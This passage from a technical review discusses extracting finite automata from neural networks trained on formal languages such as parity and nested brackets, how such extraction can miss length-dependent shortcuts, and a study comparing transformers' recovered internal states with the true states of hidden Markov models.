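| Parity | 0.982 | 0.610 | 0.551 |

In the last three rows, the networks failed on long strings, yet extraction produced the correct rule, which is the reverse of what Huang and colleagues found. The parity networks had not even fitted their training data. Extraction probably succeeded because short strings are enough to tell the states of these small automata apart. The algorithm stops there unless the approximate check finds a counterexample, so the extracted automaton describes how the network behaves on short strings.

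The perfect agreement in the first row is also misleading. A single 0 anywhere makes a string invalid in this language. One of the networks recognized this by attending to zeros, but when Adriaensen and Maene gave it a 0 followed only by ones, at position 54 it no longer detected the 0, because the 0 received too little attention among so many other symbols. A random string has a chance of only about one in 9 × 10¹⁵ of ending in 53 ones, so even random strings of a thousand symbols did not reveal the problem. They found the failure by identifying which symbols determine the automaton's state and surrounding them with symbols that do not matter. An extracted automaton can help design such tests even when it does not describe the network at every length.

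### Automata without a reject state

Training on valid strings alone changes the extracted automaton. Adriaensen and Maene repeated the experiment with networks that saw only valid strings and predicted the legal next symbols. For brackets of depth one, the correct automaton has three states: depth 0, depth 1 and a reject state for strings that contain a mistake. The extracted automaton had only the first two, and it stayed in its current state when it received an illegal bracket.

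This automaton described the networks almost perfectly on random strings of about 100 symbols. The networks scored only 0.045 against the correct automaton on the same strings, but they marked the first illegal symbol in every string as illegal, which is enough to reject the string.

The depth-four program of Huang and colleagues also has no reject state, but it handles mistakes differently. After `)(`, its count is back at zero, whereas an automaton that ignores illegal brackets would skip the `)` and be at depth one. Training on valid strings alone cannot distinguish these two rules.

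### What a shortcut looks like as an automaton

The automaton of a shortcut may be larger or smaller than that of the rule:

| Behaviour | States needed | Shortest string that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, correct for any number of ones | 2 | none |
| Parity, correct up to 20 ones and then always "even" | 21 | 21 ones |
| Two types of bracket, nested up to four deep | 31 and a reject state | none |
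| The same brackets, using only the last symbol | at most 5 | `([]` or `[[]` |

A network that looks up the number of ones in a limited table corresponds to a chain of states, one for each total, that ends where the table ends. But prefixes with no ones and with two ones behave identically until at least 19 more ones follow. An extraction method that tests only shorter strings will merge their states and return the correct two-state automaton, even though the network learned a shortcut.

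If a network uses only the last few symbols, a given sequence long enough to fill that window takes the extracted automaton to the same state, whichever state it starts from. Adriaensen and Maene call such a sequence a reset sequence. In the correct automaton for nested brackets, a matched pair such as `[]` instead returns the automaton to the state it was in, provided the depth limit leaves room for the pair. If every sequence of a certain length resets the automaton extracted from a network trained on nested brackets, the network has probably learned a local shortcut.

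With unlimited depth, neither Nested nor Equal-Count has a finite automaton. Any extracted automaton must therefore stop at some depth, which may be set by the network's limit or just by the longest string the algorithm tried. The two rules still differ near the start. After an initial `)`, an automaton for Nested enters a reject state it can never leave, while one for Equal-Count can return to its starting state by reading `(`.

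### Comparing recovered states with known ones

An automaton extracted from a network can reproduce the network's answers even if the network does not represent the automaton's states. Adriaensen and Maene looked for these states in the last layer. In the networks that generalized well, strings that ended in the same state mostly produced vectors with similar directions, though on the bracket languages this was clear only for the reject state. On the language of even-length strings, the pattern held only at the training lengths. For parity, they found no such directions, although the extracted automaton was correct.

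*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared recovered states directly with known ones. The data came from hidden Markov models with four states and six symbols. In these models, a process moves at random among hidden states, and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. The transition probabilities were the same in all versions, but the symbols revealed the state clearly in the easy version and very little in the hard one. For example, the first state produced its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy version and 24% in the hard one.

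After training two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol, Abdullah X sorted their internal vectors into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states using labelled data, and counted the transitions between clusters on new sequences. The table gives the average distance between the recovered and true transition probabilities, where 0 is perfect:

| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled states |
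|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, an untrained network gave nearly the same transitions as a trained one. Even random weights pass on some information about recent symbols, and here those symbols reveal a lot about the state. A plausible set of states and transitions is therefore not evidence that the network learned them. Training clearly helped only in the medium version.

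Interventions gave stronger evidence. In the easy and medium versions, replacing a vector with one from a different cluster changed the prediction much more than using one from the same cluster. Moving a vector to the centre of a chosen cluster also brought the prediction closer to what that cluster's state should produce. In the hard version, moving a vector to the centre of a wrong cluster worked about as well as moving it to the centre of the right one.

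The networks in the hard version all learned to predict almost as well as possible, coming within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible predictor. Even that predictor identified the hidden state correctly only 38% of the time, so it has to track the probability of each state. These probabilities vary continuously and need not fall into four clusters. A network could therefore predict the four-state process almost perfectly without having four states of its own.
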